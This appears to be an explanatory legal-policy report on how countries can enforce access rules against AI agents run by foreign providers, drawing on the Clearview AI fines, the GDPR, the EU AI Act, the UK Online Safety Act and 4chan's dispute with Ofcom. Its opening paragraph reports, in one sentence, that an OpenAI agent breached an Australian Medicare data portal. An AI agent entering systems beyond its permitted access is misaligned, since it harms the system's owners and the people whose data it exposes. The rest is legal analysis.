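# Enforcing national rules on AI agents hosted abroad

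## Access rules for AI agents and the limits of state power

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing the web, logging in to accounts, buying things or running code. Older chatbots only produce text for someone to read. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, describes "action-taking" agents as ones that operate outside tools through APIs (the interfaces by which one program calls another) and can write and execute code. Because agents act over the internet, an agent on a server in one country can act in another as easily as at home. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

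Governments have begun to make rules about AI agents. An agent's provider, the company or person that runs it and offers it to users, is often in another country, where the regulating government's inspectors, police and bailiffs normally have no power. States have faced the same problem with foreign websites since the 1990s, and lawyers faced it with ships before that.

### Two kinds of access rule

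An access rule is a national rule on who may use an AI agent, or on which computer systems an agent may enter and how. User-access rules concern the provider and its customers, while agent-access rules concern the agent and someone else's system, such as a newspaper's website or a bank's. Enforcement depends a good deal on who wants the rule kept. A teenager shut out by a user-access rule will often help the provider get around it, but a bank protected by an agent-access rule has its own reasons to keep unknown agents out and usually has engineers who can try.

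China has a user-access rule in force. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a person's character and keep up a continuing emotional exchange with the user. The measures took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation, Article 14 forbids providers to offer minors a virtual relative, partner or similar intimate relationship. Providers need a parent's consent to offer a child under 14 any other anthropomorphic service, and they must take effective steps to identify which users are minors. The measures cover companions that only talk and companion agents, which also act on the user's behalf. They exclude customer-service bots, work assistants and study tools that involve no continuing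 emotional interaction.

The measures apply to services offered to the public inside China, wherever the provider is located. However, Article 22 requires a provider to file its safety assessment with the internet authority of the province where it is located, which is hard for a provider based in Singapore to do.

The best example of an agent-access rule is a bill from a single American state, New York. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, report that the state legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026 and that it was still awaiting the Governor's signature on 13 October. A broader federal bill reached the House of Representatives in July, and Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, found it still in committee in September.

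The New York bill defines a crawler as any software that accesses a website, explicitly including AI agents. Anyone who deploys one on a news site must include its name, its version and the company behind it in its user-agent string, the short line of text that identifies software to a website. The operator must also disclose every possible use of the content. Operators who deploy a crawler without these disclosures and burden the site or cause it economic harm risk civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The bill protects any qualifying news source with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York, wherever it is headquartered. Martinez and colleagues doubt that a user-agent string can hold all the required information.

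### One task, several countries

Suppose country B adopts one rule of each kind. It bars under-16s from using companion agents, and it requires any agent that enters a bank account to identify its provider. One such provider is based in country A and has no office, staff or money in country B.

The bank rule is hypothetical, but regulators and banks are already moving towards something like it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agent identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Some American banks have gone further on their own initiative. Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions in them (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026).

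Suppose a 15-year-old in country B asks the companion agent to send a friend the money for a concert ticket. If the agent does so without naming its provider, carrying out this one request breaks both rules. The request also passes through eight parts, which can be in almost as many countries.

| Part | What it does | Where it could be |
|---|---|---|
| User | Types the request | Country B |
| Device | Relays the request from a phone | Country B, though a VPN, which routes traffic through another country, can make it appear elsewhere |
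| Account | Holds the user's registration with the provider, under a contract | Country A |
| Agent program | Plans the steps, then clicks and logs in | Country A |
| Model | Works out each next step; often belongs to another company | A third country |
| Server | Runs the agent program on rented machines | A fourth country |
| Payment | Collects the monthly subscription | A fifth country |
| Target service | Holds the bank account | Country B |

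Only the user, the phone and the bank are in country B, and even they could be abroad. The user might be on holiday, or might keep the money with a foreign online bank. The agent program might run on the phone itself, in which case the provider's server would not be involved.

When an agent's parts are this scattered, it is not obvious who has accessed the bank account. An American court faced a similar question when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking. The suit concerned Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an optional agent that can shop for the user. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals took the view that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court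 Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

The case concerned one statute, and both companies were within the court's reach. But if the judges of country B read their bank rule the same way, the 15-year-old would be in breach and the provider in country A would not be liable. A legislature that wants to bind the provider has to say so in the rule. The New York bill leaves some doubt about whom it binds, because its "operator" can be an individual or a business, and a user who sends out an agent might count as one.

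### Making rules, judging cases and enforcing

Assume that country B has drafted well and the provider is clearly in breach. What country B can do next depends on which sort of jurisdiction it is using. International lawyers distinguish three:

- Jurisdiction to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) is the power to declare that a law applies to certain people or conduct.
- Jurisdiction to judge (adjudicative jurisdiction) is the power of a state's courts to hear a case and decide it.
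- Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience by seizing, searching, arresting or collecting.

Country B can use the first two from its own territory. Its parliament can apply the under-16 rule to every provider with users in country B, much as the EU's data-protection regulation (the GDPR) and its AI Act apply to some companies with no office in Europe. Its courts can summon the provider, hear the case in its absence if local procedure permits, and impose a fine of 5 million. But country B's officers can't enter a data centre in country A to copy the logs, arrest the chief executive there or seize the money in the company's bank account.

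The usual authority for this limit is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested and prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over what a Frenchman did on a French ship in international waters. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split six to six, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

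On enforcement, the Court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" in another state's territory unless international custom or a treaty permits it. But it also held that international law leaves states wide freedom to extend their laws and their courts' jurisdiction to people and acts abroad.

The Lotus judgment's permissive rule, that states may regulate conduct abroad unless international law forbids it, has lost support. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and most lawyers now expect a state to show a real link to the conduct it regulates, such as harm on its own soil. The judgment's strict rule, that a state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without permission, still stands. Turkey complied with it by making its arrest in a Turkish port, but an AI provider can keep its servers outside the territory of the state that wants to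 regulate it.

A state's power to enforce its rules normally stops at the border, and nearly all the exceptions depend on the other state's consent, as with extradition, treaties on legal assistance, or a local court that agrees to carry out a foreign judgment. States disagree on whether an investigator in country B who copies files from a server in country A without leaving the office is exercising power in country A. The border limits investigation as well as punishment. *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) points out that regulators have less power to investigate once personal data leaves their territory. Just Security notes that international law has no central enforcement mechanism, so accountability for the harm agents do across borders depends on states and their domestic legal systems.

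### The quarrel over borders in the 1990s

In the first years of the public web, legal scholars disputed whether any of this could work online. David Johnson and David Post argued in "Law and Borders" (1996) that territorial law depends on four conditions: a government controls what happens on its territory, the effects of an act fall mostly nearby, the people a law binds are those who consented to that government, and travellers know the rules have changed when they cross a border. They argued that the internet had removed all four. Because a website is equally present everywhere, they reasoned, either no state has a good claim to regulate it or every state does, in which case the site would have to obey every country's laws at once. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, with rules that its users and system operators would develop.

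Jack Goldsmith replied in "Against Cyberanarchy" (1998) that online dealings take place between real people in real places, and that states had long coped with telephone fraud and cross-border trade by applying local law to local harm. He also answered the fear that a website would be subject to every state's law at once by distinguishing between making rules and enforcing them. A hundred states may claim authority over a website, but its owner need worry only about those where the owner has assets or a presence, or that can get another state's help. When the owner is out of reach, a state can still act on what lies within its territory: its own users, local equipment, the access companies that connect them, and the banks. Some people will get around such regulation, but Goldsmith thought it could work without being perfect, by making the forbidden thing more expensive or harder to get.

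Johnson and Post were closer to the truth about the provider in country A, since Goldsmith himself concedes that country B cannot enforce its rules against a company with no people or assets there. Goldsmith was right about the bank, and agents strengthen his point. In the 1990s, users mostly went to foreign websites, but an agent often has to use a system inside the regulating state to do its job, and the state has full power over access to that system.

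Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, apply the argument to AI. They distinguish states where companies develop the large models from "deployer states", where businesses adapt those models for customers. They argue that deployer states can enforce their rules because these businesses are local and numerous, and none has the market power of the big platforms. Reaching the foreign developers is far harder. States claim almost unlimited jurisdiction online, but only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" have the power to enforce their rules abroad. The argument that deployer states can enforce their rules assumes a local deployer. The provider in the example sells directly from country A to users in country B, so country B has no such company to fine.

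### Comply, leave or ignore

That provider can comply with country B's rules, leave the market, or keep operating there and ignore the rules. A small illustrative model helps show which quantities matter in this choice. Let *M* be what the provider earns from country B, *C* the cost of compliance, *F* the fine, *p* the chance that country B ever collects the fine, and *B* (italicized to distinguish it from the country) the loss if the state blocks the service. All amounts are in millions.

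- Comply: *M* − *C*
- Leave: 0
- Ignore: *M* − *pF* − *B*

Ignoring the rules costs less than complying whenever *pF* + *B* is less than *C*. The size of the market affects only the decision whether to leave. The first row below gives the result for *M* = 1.0, *C* = 0.3, *F* = 5 and *p* = 0.02, a one-in-fifty chance of collecting the fine. Each of the other rows changes one or two figures.

| Case | Comply | Leave | Ignore | Best for the provider |
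|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | Ignore |
| Fine tripled to 15 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Comply or ignore |
| Fine of 5, and blocking costs 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | Comply |
| Small market (*M* = 0.2), fine only | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Ignore |
| Small market, and blocking takes all of it | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | Leave |

A fine of five times the provider's earnings in the market has an expected cost of only 0.1. The state would have to triple the fine, or triple the chance of collecting it, to make the provider indifferent between complying and not complying. Blocking that costs the provider 0.2 would have the same effect without country A's help. In the small market, effective blocking drives the provider out, because compliance costs more than the market is worth. That may satisfy a government concerned only with under-16s, though adults lose the service as well.

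Actual penalties vary enormously on this scale. Where no other Chinese law sets a penalty, the companion measures cap the fine at 200,000 yuan, roughly $30,000, even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. That fine would not deter a provider with the compliance costs above, even if it were certain to pay. The same article of the measures also lets the authorities order the service to stop, which is the more serious sanction. Under the New York bill, the maximum penalty for a single violation lasting a year would be about $5.5 million, close to the *F* of the model, although Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill does not make clear what counts as one violation.

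*C* includes more than legal costs. A New York law on children's chatbots, signed in October 2026 and in force from January 2027, requires providers to offer several methods of checking age, at least one of which must not rely on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. In the example, *C* also includes the lost subscriptions of every under-16 whom the provider turns away. These costs can be enough to end a product that makes little money. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, would shut their personalised agent features on 15 July 2026, the day China's companion measures took effect. The reason given for Doubao was "product adjustment", while an industry observer cited in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*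 (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested both compliance and limited commercial prospects. Neither company could have ignored the measures, since both are in China, where *p* is close to one.

The model leaves out some providers that obey foreign law out of principle or to protect their reputation, and hobbyists who give agents away and so have no earnings to lose. It also treats compliance as a single decision, although country B has two rules and *B* may differ between them. Country B's banks can refuse any agent that does not identify its provider, so the provider loses that part of its business without any action in country A. No intermediary can block the companion from reaching the 15-year-old in the same way. A provider that weighs each rule separately could well identify itself to the bank and still serve the child.

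## Laws that claim authority over foreign services

Country B can fine the companion's provider only if country B's law applies to a company in country A. British courts, for example, presume that a statute applies only within the country unless its wording shows otherwise, so a legislature that wants to bind foreign companies has to write a test for which ones the law covers. Three laws already in force contain such tests. The GDPR's test depends on whose personal data a company handles, the EU AI Act's on where someone sells a system or uses its output, and the Online Safety Act's, in Britain, mostly on where a service has its users. None of these laws is an access rule for agents, but all three already apply to some agents, and country B's drafters would probably start from one of them.

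### The tests in three laws

Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies to companies with no establishment in the EU when they handle the personal data of people in the Union in connection with offering them goods or services (paid or free) or monitoring what they do there. Protection depends on where the person is, not on nationality or residence, so the law covers a tourist in Rome but not an Italian living in Chicago. Britain kept the same test after Brexit in its own version, the UK GDPR.

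The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, decides whether a foreign website offers Europeans a service by looking for an intention to reach them. Prices in a local currency are typical evidence, but the fact that Europeans can open the site is not enough. The Board applies the test to each activity separately, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Final Guidelines On GDPR ExtraTerritoriality*. A foreign company can therefore fall under the GDPR for its European customers and stay outside it for everyone else. Contractors can fall under it too. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) gives the example of an American firm that maintains an app that a Canadian developer uses to monitor people in the EU.

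Article 2(1) of the AI Act binds any provider that places an AI system on the Union market or puts it into service there, wherever the provider has its office. It also binds foreign providers and foreign deployers (businesses or public bodies that use an AI system in their work) "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This second test is wider, so a developer in Brazil who has never sold anything in Europe could come under the Act because a client sent the system's results to a branch in Madrid. Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, but the article itself does not mention intention. It is therefore unclear how far a provider is responsible for results that a customer took into the Union without asking. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left both rules unchanged.

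Section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to services with "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or if UK users are one of its target markets. It also has them if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to people there. The Act does not define a significant number. Bristows' *The Safety Net* (2026) explains that Ofcom, the regulator, considers a service likely to meet the target-market test if it earns revenue from UK users. A service can meet the harm test without earning revenue from UK users or intending to serve them, so a forum with a few dozen British members could meet it.

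The Online Safety Act also limits its scope by type of service. It covers chatbots only if they search the internet, publish pornography or let users share content with each other, and many standalone chatbots do none of these, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, is set to bring chatbots under the illegal-content rules, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to make the change through secondary legislation.

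### The duty to appoint a representative

The GDPR and the AI Act both require some foreign companies to name a representative in the EU, a person or firm with written authority to deal with regulators on their behalf. Article 27 of the GDPR requires this of nearly every company covered by Article 3(2), except those whose processing is only occasional and low-risk. The AI Act's requirement is narrower, applying to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants (Article 22), and to developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-weight ones (Article 54).

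Regulators can contact a foreign company through its representative, but they cannot collect the company's fine from the representative. A&L Goodbody's *EDPB publishes finalised Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR* explains that regulators can start proceedings against the company through its representative, but can hold the representative itself liable only for its own duties, which are to keep records and answer requests for information. Under the AI Act, a representative must also resign and tell the authorities if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, so a provider that plans to ignore the Act will soon lose its representative.

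A company that fails to appoint a representative when the GDPR requires one risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the regulator then has to collect the fine from a company abroad, and may struggle even to deliver the decision without a local address for the company. In practice, the requirement mostly helps regulators deal with companies that already intend to comply.

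### Clearview AI

The best test of these rules so far is the case of Clearview AI, a company incorporated in Delaware. Its crawlers copy photographs of faces, many of them European, from public websites, and its software turns each face into a list of numbers so it can find similar faces quickly. A client, usually a police force, uploads a picture and receives matching photographs with links to their sources. The database held over 20 billion images in October 2022. In October 2025, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, reported that Clearview claimed to have more than 60 billion.

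In May 2021 Privacy International and three other groups filed complaints against Clearview AI in the UK, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. Regulators in five countries later fined the company.

| Country | Date of fine | Amount | Paid? | Data deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | No | No |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.55 million | No, appeal pending | No sign of it, appeal pending |
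| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No | Apparently not |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | No | Apparently not |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to about €5 million more for non-compliance | No | Apparently not |

Austria's regulator also found Clearview's conduct illegal but imposed no fine. The entries on payment in the EU rest mainly on *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, which found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid nothing. An Italian data-protection commissioner said the same month that the Italian fine was unpaid, and Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that the data were still on the company's servers. In October 2025 noyb still described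 Clearview as ignoring the EU authorities.

All the EU regulators faced the same defence. After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer said the company had no place of business and no customers in the EU, and its chief executive had said much the same about France, as Fortune (2024) reported. This would have been a strong argument if the GDPR covered only companies that offer services to people in the EU, but Article 3(2) also covers companies that monitor their behaviour, and the regulators relied on that provision. The Italian authority ruled that Clearview used its software to monitor the behaviour of people in Italy, and that it did not matter that the company sold nothing there, according to noyb's *€ 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI in Italy*.

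Clearview did not challenge any of the EU decisions in court or appoint a representative. According to Solomon, the Greek authority therefore had to send its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. In September 2024 the consulate recorded that nobody from the company had come to receive it. The Greek regulator's spokesperson told Solomon that it could not even register the fine for collection, because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe.

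#### The British litigation

Clearview fought enforcement only in Britain, so only British judges have examined at length whether a privacy law can cover such a company. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, fined it £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. British law bars the ICO from collecting a penalty during an appeal, and Clearview's appeal has been running for more than four years.

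In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators' decisions, ruled for Clearview. The judges accepted that the company met the territorial test, because its clients monitored people in the UK and its database was so closely connected to that monitoring that its own work "related to" it. But the clients were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal held that the GDPR does not govern what foreign governments do. It concluded that Clearview's processing was also outside the GDPR, so the ICO had lacked jurisdiction to fine the company.

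The Upper Tribunal, in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), reversed this on 6 October 2025. The exclusion on which the First-tier Tribunal had relied concerns powers that EU member states kept for themselves, such as national security, and the panel refused to extend it to a private company because of who its customers are. The judges also gave the territorial test a wide reading:

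- "Related to" covers a company that supplies data for someone else's monitoring, even if it does no monitoring itself.
- Monitoring does not require a human to watch. The judges compared Clearview's database to a hotel's CCTV camera, which monitors the lobby from the moment it records, even if no one ever plays the tape.

Clearview's counsel had also argued that it is discourteous to other states and futile for Parliament to legislate for foreigners with no presence in the country, so judges should read such laws as narrowly as the words allow. The futility argument has some force, given what happened in Greece. The judges agreed that courts use this principle when a statute does not specify its territorial reach, but thought it could not help Clearview because the GDPR expressly covers companies abroad. Counsel conceded that on an ordinary reading the company would be in "grave difficulty".

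Clearview had run only a small British trial, in which UK clients made 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020. It argued that subjecting it to the whole GDPR for such minimal activity was disproportionate. The panel replied that proportionality might matter when a tribunal judged the fine, but did not affect whether the ICO had jurisdiction.

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. As Privacy International describes the appeal in the papers covered by Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the judges have to decide:

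- whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour
- if not, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring
- whether serving foreign states exempts it anyway

Privacy International argues that the appeal fails outright if the court finds that Clearview itself carries out monitoring. The court had not published a judgment by the start of December 2026. Even if the ICO wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified.

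#### Illinois

Clearview has said it cannot obey European deletion orders because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French. Its conduct in Illinois makes this less convincing. On 4 May 2022, two weeks before the British fine, the company settled a lawsuit over Illinois residents. It then blocked searches of photographs located in the state, and stopped processing faces from servers with Illinois addresses or from web pages with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in the URL. This filter must miss most Illinois faces, since Clearview estimated that only 2% of its images carried location data. But Clearview could have built an equally rough filter for France, and it built one for Illinois, where courts could enforce the settlement.

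### Three agents

Clearview's crawlers carry out a fixed task, so they are not quite AI agents, but the same arguments apply to agents. Suppose a provider with no presence in the EU or the UK runs one of three agents. A companion agent chats with a resident and runs errands for them. A profiling agent collects information about residents for a client abroad. A booking agent uses a domestic website for a user abroad.

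| Agent | GDPR | AI Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Applies if the provider courts local users, and perhaps even if not | Applies, usually with light duties | Location test easily met, type of service doubtful |
| Profiling | Probably applies | Doubtful | Very unlikely to apply |
| Booking | Probably does not apply | Doubtful | Very unlikely to apply |

The companion agent is the easiest case. A provider that charges in euros and advertises in Polish is offering a service to people in Poland. If local users found the agent on their own, the provider can say that it never targeted them, but a companion that remembers its users' habits, moods and friends also records their behaviour, which could well count as monitoring on the Upper Tribunal's reading. The AI Act applies too, though it mostly requires that users know they are talking to a machine. The system is not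 high-risk, and needs no representative, unless it does something like reading emotions from the user's voice. In Britain, the Online Safety Act may not cover a companion that only talks, but one that searches the web to find a concert ticket may count as a search service.

Suppose a recruiter in Texas asks the profiling agent for a dossier on every battery engineer in Milan. This is close to Clearview's business, and the GDPR probably applies to both the recruiter and the agent's provider, since the EDPB's examples include contractors. But looking up a single engineer's CV may not count as monitoring, because the EDPB expects the company to intend to reuse what it learns about behaviour. An adverse ruling by the Court of Appeal would further weaken the argument under British law.

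The AI Act may not cover the profiling agent, even though Article 5 bans using AI to build face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which is almost exactly Clearview's method. If the developer sells nothing in the Union and only police in Panama or Texas read the results, it is hard to say that anyone has placed the system on the Union market or used its output there. A European whose face is in the database may then have to rely on the GDPR alone.

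These tests work worst for the booking agent. Suppose a Canadian has an American agent reserve a room on a Portuguese hotel's website. The user is in Canada, so the provider is offering nothing to anyone in the Union, and the agent is not monitoring the hotel's staff. Only the AI Act might still apply. Its definition of an AI system mentions outputs, such as decisions, that can influence virtual environments, and a completed booking form on a Portuguese server might be one. But it seems odd to say the hotel uses the agent's output when it did not ask for the agent and may not know that an agent made the booking. A court could rule either way on whether the Act applies.

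All three laws protect people in the territory as customers, users or data subjects, but none protects domestic computer systems from outside access. A state that wants to bind the booking agent should therefore base its rule on where the system is located. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does this for hacking, which it covers if the computer was in the country. The New York crawler bill instead bases its reach on whether a site has readers in the state.

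### What a finding of jurisdiction is worth

A ruling that the law applies makes the fine valid, but it does not ensure that the company pays or deletes any photographs. The Greek regulator understood this when it chose the maximum penalty. An official told Solomon that the approach was naming and shaming, and said, "We don't expect to get the payment." Ofcom also has unpaid fines against foreign services.

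A valid decision can have effects at home even if the foreign company doesn't pay its fine. The Dutch authority ruled Clearview's service illegal, which allowed it to warn Dutch organisations that they risk substantial penalties if they use it. Clearview now appears to be reachable from the EU only through a VPN. The unpaid fines also make it expensive for the company to return, since any office or bank account it opened in Europe could be seized.

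Regulators and campaigners are also turning to the people who run the company. The Dutch authority has looked into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, where some breaches of data-protection law are crimes. If prosecutors take it up and win, executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. In the *Lotus* case, Turkey likewise waited for the officer to come into port.

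None of this has changed what Clearview does with European faces. In the terms of the earlier model, its earnings from Europe and the chance of collecting the fines are both close to zero, so blocking the service there would cost it almost nothing. Compliance would be very expensive. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argued in the Court of Appeal that a deletion order could end its business. The profiling agent's provider is in the same position, because it takes data from the regulating state and sells it elsewhere. The companion's provider has subscribers to lose in the regulating state, so a finding of jurisdiction gives the state more leverage over it, even though both providers may be equally out of reach.

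## Collecting fines in another country's courts

Suppose country B's regulator decides that the under-16 rule applies to the companion agent's provider and wants to fine the provider 5 million. The regulator has to notify the provider, reach a valid decision, get a court in country B to declare the fine a debt, and find something the provider owns. If the property is abroad, the regulator must also persuade a court there to enforce the debt. Ofcom has been trying to collect fines under Britain's Online Safety Act since 2025, mostly from foreign companies, and has collected very little.

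### From notice to money

A foreign company may dispute whether it has legally received the regulator's first letter. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom serve notices by email, even abroad. When Ofcom emailed 4chan, an American message board, the company's lawyers argued that the orders had no legal effect in the United States. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*, a law firm's account of the dispute, they said Ofcom had bypassed the two countries' treaty on mutual legal assistance. Official channels can fail too, as Greece found with Clearview. A mistake at this stage can prevent a fine from being collected years later, because courts commonly refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if the defendant had no proper notice of the case.

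If the company doesn't respond, the regulator can decide the case anyway, but it may have to guess the company's size. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but 4chan did not supply the revenue figure Ofcom requested. An appeal can then delay collection, as Clearview's has in Britain.

The provider has at least 28 days to pay. After that, Ofcom can ask a British court for a judgment that the fine is a debt, and for orders that let bailiffs seize and sell the provider's British assets. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) calls this "relatively straightforward" when a company has British assets, as the biggest technology companies typically do.

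For some providers, Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private investigators to find assets, and to find people it can serve with court papers. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where companies have to register little information. Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million*, the BBC traced the group's sites to a company called TubeCorporate, whose address in Belize appears to be the registered address of many other companies.

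If Ofcom finds a bank account abroad, it has to ask a local court to recognise the British judgment, and that court applies its own rules on which foreign judgments to enforce.

### Why courts won't collect another state's fines

Courts in most countries will, under certain conditions, enforce a foreign judgment that orders one private party to compensate another, but they usually won't collect a foreign government's fines or taxes. US Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

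The main justification for refusing to collect another country's fines is that a government may not enforce its laws on foreign territory, whether through its own bailiffs or through the local courts. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords refused to let India claim unpaid tax from a British company in liquidation. Lord Keith reasoned that collecting the tax would extend India's sovereign power into Britain. In 1929, the American judge Learned Hand had argued, more practically, that a court enforcing some foreign public laws and refusing others would have to judge other governments' policies, which he considered a job for diplomats.

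Turning a fine into a judgment debt at home does not avoid the rule against enforcing foreign penalties. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), Wisconsin had won a judgment in its own courts against a Louisiana insurer that failed to file required returns, and asked the US Supreme Court to make the company pay. The Court refused because the debt was still a penalty, even as a judgment. Most American states now have a uniform statute on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and other penalties. An American court may still choose to enforce a foreign fine, but it has no duty to.

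Courts generally won't enforce a foreign judgment that punishes a wrong against the public, but they may enforce one that gives an injured person a remedy. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit let a copyright holder pursue a French award of €2 million in California, partly because the money would go to the copyright holder and not to the French state. Ofcom's fines go to the public purse and are meant to deter, so they clearly count as punishment.

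The rule against enforcing foreign fines applies whether or not the fine was reasonable. It protects a company fined for showing pornography to children as well as one fined for publishing a joke about a king. States can agree to make exceptions, and EU members collect some of one another's fines under a 2005 framework decision.

### Speech and the American courts

American courts also refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, even when a private person won them. The leading case is *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff*. Vladimir Telnikoff, a Russian émigré, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* in 1984 that the BBC's Russian service employed too few ethnic Russians. Vladimir Matusevitch replied with a letter accusing him of racialist views. Telnikoff sued for libel in London, where a jury awarded him £240,000, and then tried to collect in Maryland,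 where Matusevitch lived.

A federal court in Washington refused to enforce an English defamation award in 1995, and Maryland's highest court took the same view in 1997. English law required defendants to prove that a defamatory statement was true, whereas American law usually requires the claimant to prove that it was false and, in many cases, that the speaker was seriously at fault. The judges thought that enforcing the award would bring the English rule into Maryland.

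Congress wrote this approach into statute with the SPEECH Act of 2010, after a Saudi businessman won a libel judgment in London against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book had sold about two dozen copies in Britain. The Act bars state and federal courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. An American who has lost such a case abroad can also ask a federal court to declare the judgment unenforceable before anyone tries to collect.

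4chan's complaint against Ofcom called the regulator's threats and fines "foreign judgments that would restrict speech under U.S. law", according to Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms sue the UK over its age verification law*. But the SPEECH Act probably doesn't cover them, because it applies to court judgments for defamation and similar claims, and Ofcom is a regulator that fined 4chan mainly for having no age checks. 4chan would do better to rely on the broader constitutional principle in *Matusevitch*.

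### What the Hague Convention leaves out

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 obliges its members to enforce one another's court judgments in civil and commercial matters. It has applied in the EU since September 2023 and in Britain since July 2025. As of that month, the United States had signed but not ratified it.

Article 1 of the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention excludes revenue, customs and administrative matters. Katten's *A Byrne storm is brewing* warns that this could make it difficult for Ofcom to use the Convention, even with an English debt judgment.

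The Convention also excludes defamation and privacy, so a person who won damages from a foreign provider for misusing personal data could not rely on it either. For harm outside a contract, the main ground for enforcement covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only where the harmful act took place in the state that gave the judgment. If a foreign agent emptied a customer's bank account by mistake, this ground would not cover the bank's loss, because money in an account is not tangible property.

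### 4chan v. Ofcom

4chan is an anonymous message board run by a Delaware company with no office or staff in Britain. According to Katten, it has over 20 million visitors a month, about 1.4 million of them British. In March 2025 Ofcom decided that this was enough to bring the site under the Online Safety Act. It asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not answer, and in August Ofcom provisionally decided to fine it £20,000.

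On 27 August 2025, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, both American forums, sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington. Kiwi Farms had already blocked British users, and Ofcom had suspended its inquiry into that site. According to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom’s jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act*, the companies wanted a permanent injunction against enforcement of the Act in the United States and a declaration that Ofcom's demands had no force there.

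Ofcom went on fining 4chan while the case was pending.

| Date | Reason | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No answer to two information notices | £20,000, plus £6,000 in daily penalties |
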